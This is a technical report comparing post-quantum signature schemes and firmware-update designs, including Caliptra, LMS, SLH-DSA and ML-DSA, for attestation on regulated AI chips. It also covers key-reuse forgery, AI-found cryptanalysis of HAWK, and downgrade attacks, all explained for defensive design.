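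Cryptographers call LMS and XMSS stateful because the signer has to keep track of which sets it has used. SLH-DSA doesn't require this. At its largest size, it has 2^64 keys at the bottom of a stack of trees, and each key can safely sign a few messages. SLH-DSA picks a key pseudorandomly for every signature, so the same key will almost never be used often enough to be dangerous. Each tree signs the top of the one below it, so a signature has to include material from every layer, which makes it very long.

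### Why reusing a one-time key permits forgery

Suppose a manufacturer restores its signing server from yesterday's backup and signs a second firmware image with chains it has already used. At one position, the first digest has the byte 200 and the second has 40. An attacker now knows the value 40 steps along that chain and can hash forwards to sign any byte from 40 to 255. At every other position, including those for the checksum, the attacker can likewise hash forwards from the lower of the two values.

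The attacker can now sign any digest that is at least as high as the lower value at all 26 positions. Few digests qualify, but the attacker can find one without a quantum computer or a weakness in the hash function, by repeatedly changing unused bytes at the end of altered firmware. The 24 message bytes all qualify about once in 160,000 attempts, but a digest with high message bytes has a low checksum, so the checksum bytes rarely qualify at the same time. By a rough calculation, finding a digest that qualifies at every position typically takes around a hundred million attempts for this version of LMS, or about a minute on a laptop.

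A manufacturer can manage this risk because it signs perhaps a few hundred firmware images a year, in a controlled building, with a hardware module that advances its counter before releasing each signature. The risk is much greater for a chip. A regulator might challenge it once a minute, which would use up a million one-time keys in two years, and an owner could exhaust them sooner by sending challenges continuously. The chip would also have to store its counter in memory inside a machine that the owner controls. If the owner restored an old copy of that memory, or cut the power between the signature and the counter update, they would get two signatures from the same one-time key. The owner couldn't reset a counter made of fuses, but it would need a million fuses, more than a chip can spare.

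### Sizes and speeds

The sizes in the table come from NIST's standards, except those for FN-DSA, which come from the Falcon submission. The times are approximate and assume optimised software on one core of a server processor. For hash-based schemes, the table gives the number of hashes instead of a time, because their speed depends almost entirely on how fast the hardware computes hashes. A server core computes several million per second.

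| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Cost of signing | Cost of verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | 96 | 96 | under 1 ms | about 1 ms |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 0.1 ms | under 0.1 ms |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 0.2 ms | 0.1 ms |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | 0.2 ms | under 0.1 ms |
| FN-DSA-1024 | 1,793 | 1,280 | 0.3 ms | 0.1 ms |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | about 2 million hashes | about 2,000 hashes |
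| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | about 3 million hashes | about 4,400 hashes |
| LMS, 24-byte hashes, 20 levels | 48 | 1,140 | about 3,200 hashes | about 3,500 hashes |

ML-DSA is at least as fast as the curve it would replace, so its main drawback is the size of its keys and signatures. Moving the H100's chain of five certificates from P-384 to ML-DSA-87 would increase their total size from about 1 kilobyte to 36 kilobytes. That increase is trivial for a data-centre network but not for a security processor with limited memory.

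LMS signatures are short, but the signer has to compute about seven billion hashes to build the whole tree before it can publish its public key. Verifying an SLH-DSA-256s signature takes little computation, but producing one takes a server core a large fraction of a second and a small processor much longer. That delay would make a location check useless.

### What the NSA requires for firmware

Chip makers that sell to the US government have fewer options. The NSA's list of algorithms for national security systems is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, by the NSA's Stern (2026), gives ML-DSA-87 as the general-purpose signature and LMS or XMSS specifically for software and firmware. Equipment must switch by 2030 and whole systems by 2031, although particular product lines may get their own dates. Stern doesn't expect major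 revisions to the list during the transition.

In its FAQ, the NSA also allows ML-DSA-87 for signing firmware. It approves every LMS parameter set but recommends the one with SHA-256 shortened to 192 bits, which is the version in the table. A quantum search for an input matching a 192-bit hash would still take around 2^96 steps.

LMS and XMSS also have versions that stack several trees, which let several signing modules share one public key. *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0* (Stern, 2024) confirms that the suite permits only the single-tree versions. A manufacturer that wants a spare module therefore needs a separate LMS key for it, and the boot ROM has to recognise both keys from the start. Otherwise, if the module holding the only recognised key failed, nobody could update the chips again.

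SLH-DSA is a NIST standard, but it isn't in CNSA 2.0, and national security systems aren't allowed to use it, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. FN-DSA isn't in CNSA 2.0 either. Its standard, FIPS 206, was still a draft in May 2026, nearly four years after NIST selected the scheme. A designer who has to finish a boot ROM in 2027 can't rely on a standard whose details may still change.

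### The attack on HAWK

NIST has also been looking for additional signature schemes. In May 2026 it advanced nine candidates to the third round, and HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK.

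HAWK's public key is a disguised description of the simplest lattice, the points with whole-number coordinates. The private key is the transformation that removes the disguise. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could find the private key faster by using a nontrivial automorphism, a symmetry that maps the lattice onto itself, other than obvious ones such as reversing every direction. That work left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry efficiently for HAWK, and Mythos has since found one.

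The attack reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a challenge version that the designers provided as a target. The versions meant for use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, are still impractical to attack because the new method still takes exponential time. But HAWK keys would have to double in size to regain their former security, which would remove most of the reason for choosing the scheme. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day.

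Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours, and Anthropic estimates the cost at $100,000. The supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on project management. Two copies of the model worked together on the central idea, which one dismissed as infeasible before the other found a way to use it.

The attack on HAWK has only limited bearing on ML-DSA, which depends on different problems. Anthropic itself says the attack is specific to HAWK and leaves other lattice schemes unaffected. More generally, the attack shows that a flaw can surface late. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding this one, yet a company could find it in a few days for less than the price of a few data-centre GPUs. If a boot ROM had used HAWK, nobody could have corrected the flaw there.

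Anthropic also worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a common test that others can use to measure how well language models attack many ciphers. Anthropic plans to use it to track new models. It says that within a year models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that human reviewers had missed. The HAWK attack is good evidence that models can find such flaws, because anyone can run the code. Hash functions have held up better so far. In the same post, Anthropic reports that attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon improved by less than a factor of ten, though the signatures in the table use neither function.

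### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic released four more papers, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. They concern the structured lattices behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, NIST's standard for key establishment. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for problems that include module learning with errors. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial if the problem grows in a particular way. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

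A new attack can be faster than an old one on very large problems and still be useless at the sizes used in practice. As an illustration, using formulas that are not from the paper, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the old attack needs 2^256 steps and the new one needs 2^1000. The new attack becomes faster once n passes about 9,000. At n = 1,048,576, it needs 2^8000 steps and the old one needs 2^262144, so both are still infeasible.

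The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Anthropic found the real algorithm also dramatically slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM said that an attack on even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would require far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave the figure in qubits rather than operations, but either requirement rules out a real attack. Attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice schemes did not improve.

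Lyubashevsky is a member of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which 21 cryptographers formed that weekend to assess the results. The group called the amount of computation the attack needs "galactic", but it expects researchers to improve the method soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. It is unclear whether any improvement could reduce the computation needed to break the standards at their actual sizes. Some members have a professional stake in the answer, since IBM helped develop both standards. But Anthropic, which would gain prestige from a practical attack, tried to extend its own result into one and failed.

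The group advised organisations to continue migrating, to choose the highest security level each application can support, and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. It also asked NIST to prioritise standardising more varied schemes, even less efficient ones. Delaying migration would leave organisations relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which far smaller quantum computers could break.

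The papers prove a theorem about very large problems. Nobody can test the algorithm by running it, so it is useful that a version of the main claims is available in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The idea that structured lattices may have further weaknesses is an inference, which Anthropic cautiously calls a "limited signal" that lowers its long-term confidence. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

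A separate claim from August is still in dispute. Daniel Simon, whose 1990s work helped inspire Shor's algorithm, posted a draft describing a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which has known links to lattices. Three other researchers then published a theorem against his approach. He revised the draft in October, and they had not withdrawn their objection by 11 October.

### The December statements

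On 2 December the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to start moving to post-quantum algorithms immediately. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes its warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement" later. The advisory restated CNSA 2.0, including its lattice-based algorithms. The main steps, listed in iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, are to set up post-quantum roots of trust, then reissue certificates and re-sign firmware with the new algorithms. Organisations should also switch off the old settings and isolate systems they can't upgrade.

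In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the systems affected, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Anthropic's published lattice results don't seem to fit the agencies' description of the discoveries well, because they have no effect at the sizes in use.

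Outsiders have tried to work out what else the agencies might have meant. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla says it understands that someone has made a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers. Mozilla has not seen the discovery, but it is planning as though a well-resourced state could now break such a system. It does not believe P-384 is at immediate risk.

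According to Gigazine's *NSAによる耐量子暗号への移行勧告は一体何を意味するのか？* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the NSA's advisory singled out the curve P-256 and the scheme Ed25519 but not RSA. For systems that can't yet use ML-DSA, the NSA recommended P-384 or 3072-bit RSA, and failing that, 2048-bit RSA. P-256 and Ed25519 were never in the NSA's previous suite, which could explain why it singled them out. But 2048-bit RSA wasn't in that suite either, and cryptographers usually rate it as weaker than P-256 against ordinary computers, so the NSA's preference for it suggests a specific worry about curves. That worry could still be about quantum computers, since current estimates are that they would need fewer resources to break P-256 than 2048-bit RSA.

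This makes the forecasts behind Mosca's inequality less reassuring, because they assume that an attacker needs a quantum computer, but it doesn't show that anyone can break the curve in NVIDIA's GPUs. Still, a designer has little reason to risk using that curve in a new boot ROM when the alternatives are ready.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre addressed only the published lattice papers. According to ITPro, it judged the necessary resources to be far beyond any realistic future computer and kept its migration timetable. Under that timetable, organisations should plan by 2028, migrate their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Like the review group, the centre advised making algorithms easy to replace.

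### A choice for each job

LMS with a single tree is the best choice for firmware. The example chip's boot ROM has to rely on one algorithm until 2038, so that algorithm's security should rest on as few assumptions as possible. LMS depends only on a hash function, which the chip already uses for its firmware measurements, while a lattice signature also depends on a lattice problem being hard. Checking an LMS signature takes about 3,500 hashes and very little code beyond the hash itself.

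Most of the work falls on the manufacturer. It has to keep an exact count of the one-time keys it has used, protect that count through every backup and repair, and create any spare keys before the chips are made. An error in the count would let an attacker forge firmware with an ordinary laptop. A company that doubts it can manage this for eleven years should use SLH-DSA in the boot ROM instead, if its customers don't require CNSA 2.0. It would have to store a 30-kilobyte signature with each image, and signing an image would take up to about a second. If its customers do require CNSA 2.0, the remaining option is ML-DSA-87, which depends on structured lattices.

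Certificates are easier to replace, but a forged one can do almost as much damage. The manufacturer doesn't sign them on the chip or under time pressure, so it can use SLH-DSA at every step from the root key down to the certificate for each chip's identity key. An attacker who later broke ML-DSA would then have to recover device keys one at a time. Using SLH-DSA for the root alone would achieve much less, because the attacker could break the key below it and forge certificates. The root would still help with recovery, since the manufacturer could use it to certify new keys.

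Each SLH-DSA signature adds about 30 kilobytes to a certificate. All chips of one model share the upper certificates, so the verifier can store those once and fetch only each chip's own. A manufacturer that also sells to national security customers could issue a second certificate for the same device key, signed with ML-DSA-87. The manufacturer can sign its files of reference values with the same algorithm as the certificates, because it doesn't need to sign either quickly.

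The chip itself should sign live attestations with ML-DSA-87, which needs no counter, signs quickly and avoids floating-point arithmetic. FN-DSA's signatures are shorter, but not by enough to justify the difficulties of using it on a processor in the owner's possession. A future weakness in lattices would be easier to accept here, because each attestation matters for only a few seconds and the chip can move to another algorithm if its designer has made that possible. ML-DSA-44 would roughly halve the signature size and signing time, but the difference is small in absolute terms, and the review group favours the larger version.

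Software bugs may be a more immediate danger than mathematical attacks. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) uses failures in software for Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, as a case study. It also discusses adding an elliptic-curve signature to every message to limit the damage from such bugs. This would add only 96 bytes to an attestation, but it gives no protection unless the verifier requires both signatures.

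Archived records must stay credible the longest, until 2048 in the example, and the chip's ML-DSA signature is a weak basis for that. The regulator can add its own signature when it receives a report and choose the algorithm without regard to the chip. SLH-DSA suits this well. One signature a day over a digest of all that day's reports would add about 11 megabytes a year, however many chips report.

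## Designing a chip whose algorithms can be replaced

LMS, SLH-DSA and ML-DSA-87 are good choices for the example chip, but any of them could fail before the last chip retires in 2038. The circuits and code that run them could fail too. How much the manufacturer can then repair depends on which layer of the chip contains the failed part. The lowest layers are the hardest to change, and all the layers above rely on them.

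### What can change after manufacture

The boot ROM stays the same for the life of the chip. Some chips can correct a few ROM instructions through fuses, but a new signature scheme needs thousands. Barker and colleagues use secure boot as their example of code that nobody can update. Where hardware can't change, they advise designers to build in the best and most conservative variant of each cryptographic function, and to work out with cryptographers what security the device will need over its whole life. For the example chip, that advice favours LMS over ML-DSA in the boot ROM.

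A manufacturer with an old boot ROM might add a newer signature check to the code that runs after the ROM. Espressif (2026), which makes microcontrollers for connected devices, built a prototype that does this. The ROM still checks an ECDSA signature, and later code checks an ML-DSA signature covering both the application and its ECDSA signature. But the ROM checks that later code only with ECDSA, so an attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures can replace it with a version that skips the ML-DSA check. The extra check helps against an attacker who can change only the application, but the owner of an AI chip can usually rewrite all the firmware stored on the card.

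Fuses are slightly more flexible because signed code can program them after the chip is sold, although a programmed fuse can't be reset. They can select an algorithm already in the ROM, revoke a key or raise a version counter, but there are too few of them to hold a new algorithm.

Accelerators are circuits for one kind of calculation, such as multiplying the polynomials in ML-DSA. Barker and colleagues point out that nobody can alter these circuits after manufacture. This protects them from attackers, but correcting a design error means replacing the chip. The exception is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after installation.

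The signing firmware is the first part that the manufacturer can replace completely, provided the new version passes the ROM's check. With enough memory, it can sign with an algorithm that nobody had invented when the chip was made. Software for ML-DSA-87 needs between 10 and 120 kilobytes of working memory, with slower versions needing less. Storing the keys takes much less. An early draft at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, suggests that small devices store only the seed from which they generate a private key, which for ML-DSA-87 takes 32 bytes instead of 4,896.

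Certificates are only data, so a manufacturer can issue new ones at any time. The difficulty is knowing which keys deserve them.

### Several keys from one device secret

A chip can derive the keys for all its algorithms from one stored secret. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, has standardised a layered scheme for doing this, called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). It relies on a key-derivation function, which combines a secret with a label to produce a new secret that looks random. The same inputs always give the same output, so the chip can recompute its keys every time it boots. Someone who learns one output can't use it to work out the original secret or the output for a different label.

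Caliptra follows this scheme. It is an open-source root of trust, the block of a data-centre chip that checks the first firmware and holds the device keys. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the group that hosts the project, lists Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD as partners, although the H100 uses NVIDIA's own security processors. The ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* sets out what happens when a version 2.1 chip powers on:

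1. The ROM unscrambles a device secret stored in the fuses, derives an intermediate secret from it and erases the original.
2. From the intermediate secret, it derives one seed with the label "idevid_ecc_key" and another with the label "idevid_mldsa_key". The first generates a key pair for ECDSA on P-384 and the second a key pair for ML-DSA-87. These are the chip's permanent identity keys.
3. It mixes the intermediate secret with up to 256 bits that the owner can program into fuses, and derives a second pair of keys.
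4. It mixes in the digest of the first firmware and the chip's security settings, and derives a third pair. That firmware then does the same for the firmware after it.

At each layer, the older key signs a certificate for the newer key of the same algorithm. This creates two parallel chains, one for ECDSA and one for ML-DSA, and a verifier can accept either or require both. An attacker who computes the ECDSA private key with a quantum computer learns nothing about the ML-DSA key, because deriving one key from the other would require inverting the key-derivation function.

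If the ROM contained the code for a third algorithm, that algorithm would need only one more label. Firmware that adds the algorithm later runs only after the ROM has overwritten the secrets behind the permanent identity. It could derive a device key from the secret it receives, but that key would change whenever the measured firmware changed, as the H100's attestation key does.

Caliptra 2.1 may offer a way around this, because its ROM also derives secrets that survive firmware updates. One set has a secret for each security version of the firmware. Applying a one-way function to the secret for version 8 gives the secret for version 7, but not the reverse. A designer could derive the new algorithm's key from one of these secrets, so that the key stays the same across updates and older firmware with known flaws can't derive it.

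### Why a new key still needs a certificate

Suppose an update in 2034 gives each example chip a key for a new algorithm. The chip sends its new public key to the regulator, who needs evidence that the key came from a genuine chip and not from a program on the owner's laptop. The chip could sign the new key with its old one, but if the old algorithm has already failed, the program could forge that signature. Asking the manufacturer to certify the key doesn't help, because the manufacturer can't tell where the key came from either. Inspectors could connect their own equipment to every chip, but that would be slow in a data centre with ten thousand of them.

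This problem doesn't arise at the factory, because the manufacturer has the chip on its own test equipment. The manufacturer can have the chip derive keys for several algorithms, certify them all, and leave the spares unused until they're needed. If it signs those certificates with SLH-DSA, as the previous section recommended, they will still be good evidence after ECDSA or ML-DSA fails. The regulator can then change its acceptance rule without anyone having to identify the chips again.

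Spares of this kind help only if the designer guessed correctly which algorithms would survive. A more general spare is an SLH-DSA key that the chip uses only to certify its own later keys. SLH-DSA is too slow for live attestations, but the chip might need to make only a handful of these signatures in its life, and each would probably take a few seconds with a hash circuit. When a new algorithm arrived, the firmware would derive a key for it and sign that key's certificate with the spare. This method would keep working unless the hash function failed. It also depends on the ROM's firmware check, because altered firmware could use the spare to certify a key that the owner had made on a laptop.

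Caliptra has part of this arrangement. During manufacture, the ROM can produce two certificate requests, one for each identity key. Each request is signed with its key to prove that the chip holds it. The requests also carry a keyed hash, so that nobody on the factory's network can substitute a different key. Version 1.0 lacked that protection, and CHIPS Alliance (2024) warned that someone in the supply chain could submit their own request and obtain a certificate for it. Once the manufacturer has certified both keys, each serves as a backup for the other. But Caliptra has no hash-based signing key, so if elliptic-curve and lattice-based signatures both failed, it would have no secure key left to certify a successor.

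Caliptra has fuses that the chip's owner can program to give it new keys. They exist because someone may have copied the device secret before the chip reached its buyer, and the manufacturer can't renew the permanent identity. Whoever copied the secret can't derive the new keys, but those keys use the same two algorithms, so programming the fuses doesn't replace a broken algorithm.

Larger signatures also affect where certificates can be stored. CHIPS Alliance recommends keeping the identity certificate's signature in fuses and rebuilding the rest of the certificate from a template. An ECDSA signature needs 768 fuses, but an ML-DSA-87 signature would need 37,016 and an SLH-DSA-256s signature 238,336. Certificates aren't secret, so the manufacturer can keep them in a database instead and give the regulator a copy. The owner then can't obstruct a migration by losing an unused certificate.

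A manufacturer that kept a copy of every device secret could compute any future public key itself, so it would not need certificate requests. Caliptra allows such copies in principle, because the secret can come from outside equipment instead of the chip's own random number generator. But anyone who obtained the copies could impersonate every chip, so a regulator should insist that the secret is generated inside the chip and never leaves it.

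### How Caliptra checks its firmware

Caliptra's support for post-quantum signatures has grown with each major version.

| Version | Firmware signatures the ROM checks | Algorithms the chip signs with |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ECDSA alone, or ECDSA and LMS | ECDSA |
| 2.0 | ECDSA and either LMS or ML-DSA-87 | ECDSA and ML-DSA-87 |
| 2.1 | ECDSA and either LMS or ML-DSA-87 | ECDSA and ML-DSA-87 |

In version 1.1 of Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance gave chip makers one fuse for adding the LMS check. Version 2.0 made a post-quantum check compulsory and provided two fuses for choosing the scheme. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, version 2.1 added the key-establishment scheme ML-KEM and a mode in which other code hashes the message before the ML-DSA circuit signs it.

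The 2.1 ROM starts from a 384-bit hash in the fuses, which covers two lists of the manufacturer's keys. One list has up to four ECDSA keys, and the other has up to 32 LMS keys or four ML-DSA keys. The firmware arrives with both lists. The ROM hashes them, compares the result with the hash in the fuses, confirms that the keys in use are on the lists and that no fuse has revoked them, and then checks both signatures. If either signature fails, the firmware doesn't run. The signatures cover only a short header, and a series of hashes links the header to the rest of the firmware, so the number of signature checks doesn't depend on the firmware's size.

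The ROM then repeats the check with two signatures from the chip's owner. A regulator or treaty body could hold the keys for this second check instead if the chip maker put a hash of those keys in the fuses. That body and the chip maker would then both have to approve any update to the chips, which is close to the shared approval that Petrie and Aarne want for flexHEG.

Requiring both algorithms forces a forger to break both. It also limits the damage if the manufacturer uses an LMS one-time key twice, because the attacker would still have to forge an ECDSA signature. Nobody is currently known to be able to do that on P-384.

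Caliptra's version of LMS suits a manufacturer with several signing modules. Each key has a tree of 15 levels, enough for 32,768 signatures, and each module can have its own key on the list. The hash chains are shorter than in the version described earlier, so checking a signature takes about 400 hashes instead of 3,500, but each signature is 1,620 bytes instead of 1,140.

Two fuses choose between LMS and ML-DSA, but changing them later wouldn't be enough to switch schemes. The hash stored in the fuses covers only the chosen scheme's keys, so the chip couldn't match it to a list of keys for the other scheme. Because the surrounding chip passes these values to Caliptra at each boot, a designer could reserve 386 more fuses for a second hash and a second choice, and switch to them if the first scheme failed. Otherwise, the manufacturer's choice at the factory is permanent. Extra fuses wouldn't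 let the ROM check SLH-DSA signatures, because it has no code to do so.

All this adds little overhead to a data-centre chip. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, and boots and generates its chain of keys in under 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz. It doesn't say which version those figures describe, and they may predate the ML-DSA circuit. The first version of that circuit, called Adams Bridge, takes up 0.114 square millimetres in a 5-nanometre process, including 57 kilobytes of memory, according to its developers. Even if the total came to half a square millimetre, it would be less than a thousandth of the H100's area of 814 square millimetres. The keys, signatures and lists that accompany the firmware add up to 16.6 kilobytes, compared with about 0.6 kilobytes for ECDSA alone.

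Memory is a tighter limit for algorithms added later. In one of its two operating modes, the mailbox that version 2.1 uses to exchange data with the rest of the chip holds only 16 kilobytes. An SLH-DSA-256s signature is about 30 kilobytes, so it would have to go through in pieces.

OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, takes a more conservative approach to its ROM. Its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* specifies ECDSA on P-256 together with SLH-DSA for the Earl Grey chip. With SLH-DSA, the manufacturer doesn't have to keep count of one-time keys. But neither algorithm is in CNSA 2.0, so a company that sells to US national security agencies would need Caliptra's combination or something like it.

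CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to use Caliptra's code without modification. Several large companies are reviewing the same ROM, so they are more likely to find a mistake before manufacture. But a mistake they all missed would be in every company's chips, and no update could remove it.

### An ML-DSA circuit that passed its tests

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mistake in an accelerator for ML-DSA-65, the middle version of the standard. An AI coding agent did much of the design work under a developer's supervision. The accelerator passed all its known-answer tests, which compare a circuit's outputs with the correct outputs for a fixed list of inputs. It then passed about 84,000 further checks.

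The flaw was in the step that discards candidate signatures with coefficients outside certain limits. The memory took two clock cycles to deliver each coefficient, but the circuit allowed only enough cycles to request them all, so it accepted or rejected each candidate before the last one or two coefficients arrived. In one case from a later test with randomised messages, the fifth candidate's only coefficient outside the limits was the last to be read. The circuit accepted that candidate instead of continuing to the eighth, as a correct signer would have, and the signature failed verification.

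Fixed tests can miss this flaw because it rarely produces a bad signature. The coefficient is spread almost evenly between −261,888 and 261,888, and a correct signer rejects values within 196 of either end. If the circuit never checks that coefficient, it should have discarded roughly one in every 1,300 signatures it produces. A list of 100 test messages would miss the flaw more than nine times out of ten.

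Park and colleagues corrected the circuit by making each scan run for one or two more positions. For their final check, they replaced the known-answer tests with a byte-for-byte comparison of the circuit and a software version on randomised messages. The corrected circuit produced 301,343 signatures without a mismatch. They could install the correction because they had built the accelerator on an FPGA, whereas the flaw would have stayed in an ordinary GPU.

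A flaw like this would be another innocent reason for a chip to fail attestation, although an inspector could usually get a valid signature by asking again with a new nonce. A faulty signature that passes verification would be more serious, because a circuit that skipped some of the checks might gradually leak the private key.

Caliptra's safeguards would catch only some of these errors. Its ROM runs known-answer tests on every algorithm at power-on, which will detect a damaged circuit but could easily miss a flaw that affects one message in a thousand. The ROM also verifies each certificate signature immediately after making it. That would catch an invalid signature, but not a valid one that leaked part of the key.

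### Fixed and programmable accelerators

Adams Bridge runs all of ML-DSA in fixed circuits. Its first version supports only ML-DSA-87, and no update can patch it. A chip could instead put only the slow arithmetic in circuits and leave the rest of the algorithm to firmware.

Hassan, Makkes and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Space Exploration of Post-Quantum Cryptography Acceleration on an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU*, built a unit of this kind into an open-source GPU. One part multiplies polynomials and the other computes the SHA-3 family of hash functions. Software decides which candidate signatures to discard, so if a designer made the mistake that Park and colleagues found, a software update could fix it. Hassan and colleagues project that the unit would do the polynomial arithmetic about 36 times as fast as the GPU's ordinary instructions. They estimate its area at 0.026 square millimetres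 in a 7-nanometre process, partly by extrapolation. Adams Bridge is much larger, but it handles more of the computation and its figure includes memory and protection against physical measurement.

The unit's flexibility is still limited. The hash circuit would also help with SLH-DSA, but the polynomial circuit would go unused. The polynomial circuit supports only two moduli, 3,329 for ML-KEM and 8,380,417 for ML-DSA. FN-DSA is also a lattice scheme, but it uses 12,289, so it would gain nothing from this circuit. A multiplier that let firmware load any modulus would support more of the algorithms that might replace ML-DSA.

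Speed matters less for attestation than for most uses of signatures. Optimised software on a small 400 MHz processor would probably take tens of milliseconds to produce an ML-DSA-87 signature. That is acceptable if the regulator requests attestation once a minute and excludes signing from the timed part of any location check.

Fixed circuits have a stronger advantage in resisting attacks that measure power consumption. The owner has the chip for years and can record its power use during thousands of signatures, looking for patterns that depend on the private key. Caliptra 2.1's circuits for ML-DSA and ML-KEM include countermeasures against this. An algorithm added later as firmware would have only software protections, which are usually weaker and slower.

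The best design for the example chip therefore combines a protected ML-DSA circuit for routine attestations with a hash circuit, a general multiplier and perhaps 128 kilobytes of spare memory for a replacement algorithm that runs mainly in firmware. The firmware should be able to bypass the ML-DSA circuit, in case the flaw is in the circuit rather than the mathematics.

### A fallback based on shared secrets

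All of these designs assume that at least one signature scheme remains usable. A chip can also authenticate itself without signatures if it shares a secret key with the regulator. The chip derives this key from its device secret under a separate label, and the factory gives the regulator a copy. To answer a challenge, the chip uses the key to compute an HMAC, a keyed hash, of the nonce and its measurements. The regulator does the same calculation and compares the results.

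This method has no algebraic structure for Shor's algorithm to exploit, and finding a 256-bit key with Grover's algorithm would still take about 2^128 steps. The reply is also short, and a hash circuit can compute an HMAC in microseconds, so the computation would add almost nothing to the radius in a location check. Caliptra 2.1 already has commands for deriving a stable key from the device secret and computing an HMAC with it, although CHIPS Alliance designed them mainly for transferring ownership.

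The drawback is that anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one. With a signature, the regulator holds only the public key and can show a report to a court, another government or the chip's owner, who can each check it independently. With a shared key, the regulator could have written the report itself. If one country's inspector accuses another country of altering a chip's firmware, the accused country can say that the inspector invented the evidence, and nobody else can tell who is lying. The regulator's store of keys is also a valuable target, because a thief who copied it could forge reports from every chip.

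Giving each party a different key would limit the damage. The chip could derive one key for each inspecting country and use each key to attach a separate HMAC to its reports. No country could forge a report that would convince another, and if one country's key were stolen, the others' checks would still work. But the factory has to distribute the keys before the chips are sold, so a country that joined the treaty later would have none. If two countries disagreed about whether a report was genuine, a third would still have no way to tell which was right.

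Shared keys are therefore better suited to recovery than to routine attestation. If every certified signature scheme failed, a chip could use its shared key once to send the regulator a new public key for whichever signature algorithm cryptographers still trusted. The regulator would certify that key, and other parties could then check the chip's signatures, though they would have to trust that the regulator had certified the right key. A spare SLH-DSA key avoids that problem because anyone can check the certificate it signs, so the shared key should be the last resort.

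## How downgrade attacks exploit the weakest algorithm

A chip that can sign with several algorithms can keep working after one of them fails, but it is secure only if verifiers stop accepting the failed one. Until they do, an attacker can get the chip and verifier to use it. This has happened repeatedly on the web, where engineers added strong algorithms but left weak ones enabled so that old software could still connect. The problem is harder for attestation because the attacker may own the chip.

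### Tampering with the list of algorithms

Suppose a verifier and a chip both support ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA, and someone has learned to forge ECDSA signatures. The two sides first have to agree on an algorithm:

1. The verifier sends a list containing ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA.
2. An attacker on the network between them deletes ML-DSA-87 and passes on the rest.
3. The chip receives a list that an old verifier might have sent, and selects ECDSA.
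4. The verifier sees the choice, assumes that the chip is an old one, and continues.

The attacker can now impersonate the chip, even though both sides followed the rules and would have preferred ML-DSA-87. *What's in a Downgrade?* (2018) analyses fifteen published downgrade attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures websites.

The usual defence is to sign the transcript, the full record of messages so far. In the example, the chip's transcript lists one algorithm and the verifier's lists two, so the chip's signature fails when the verifier checks it against its own transcript.

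Signing the transcript prevents this attack only if the attacker can't forge the signature. Here the altered list made the chip sign with ECDSA, which the attacker can forge. The attacker replaces the chip's signature with a forged one over the verifier's version of the transcript, and the verifier's check succeeds. Signing the transcript helps when the weak option is something other than the signature, such as the method for agreeing on an encryption key, but it can't protect the choice of signature algorithm once one of the accepted algorithms is broken.

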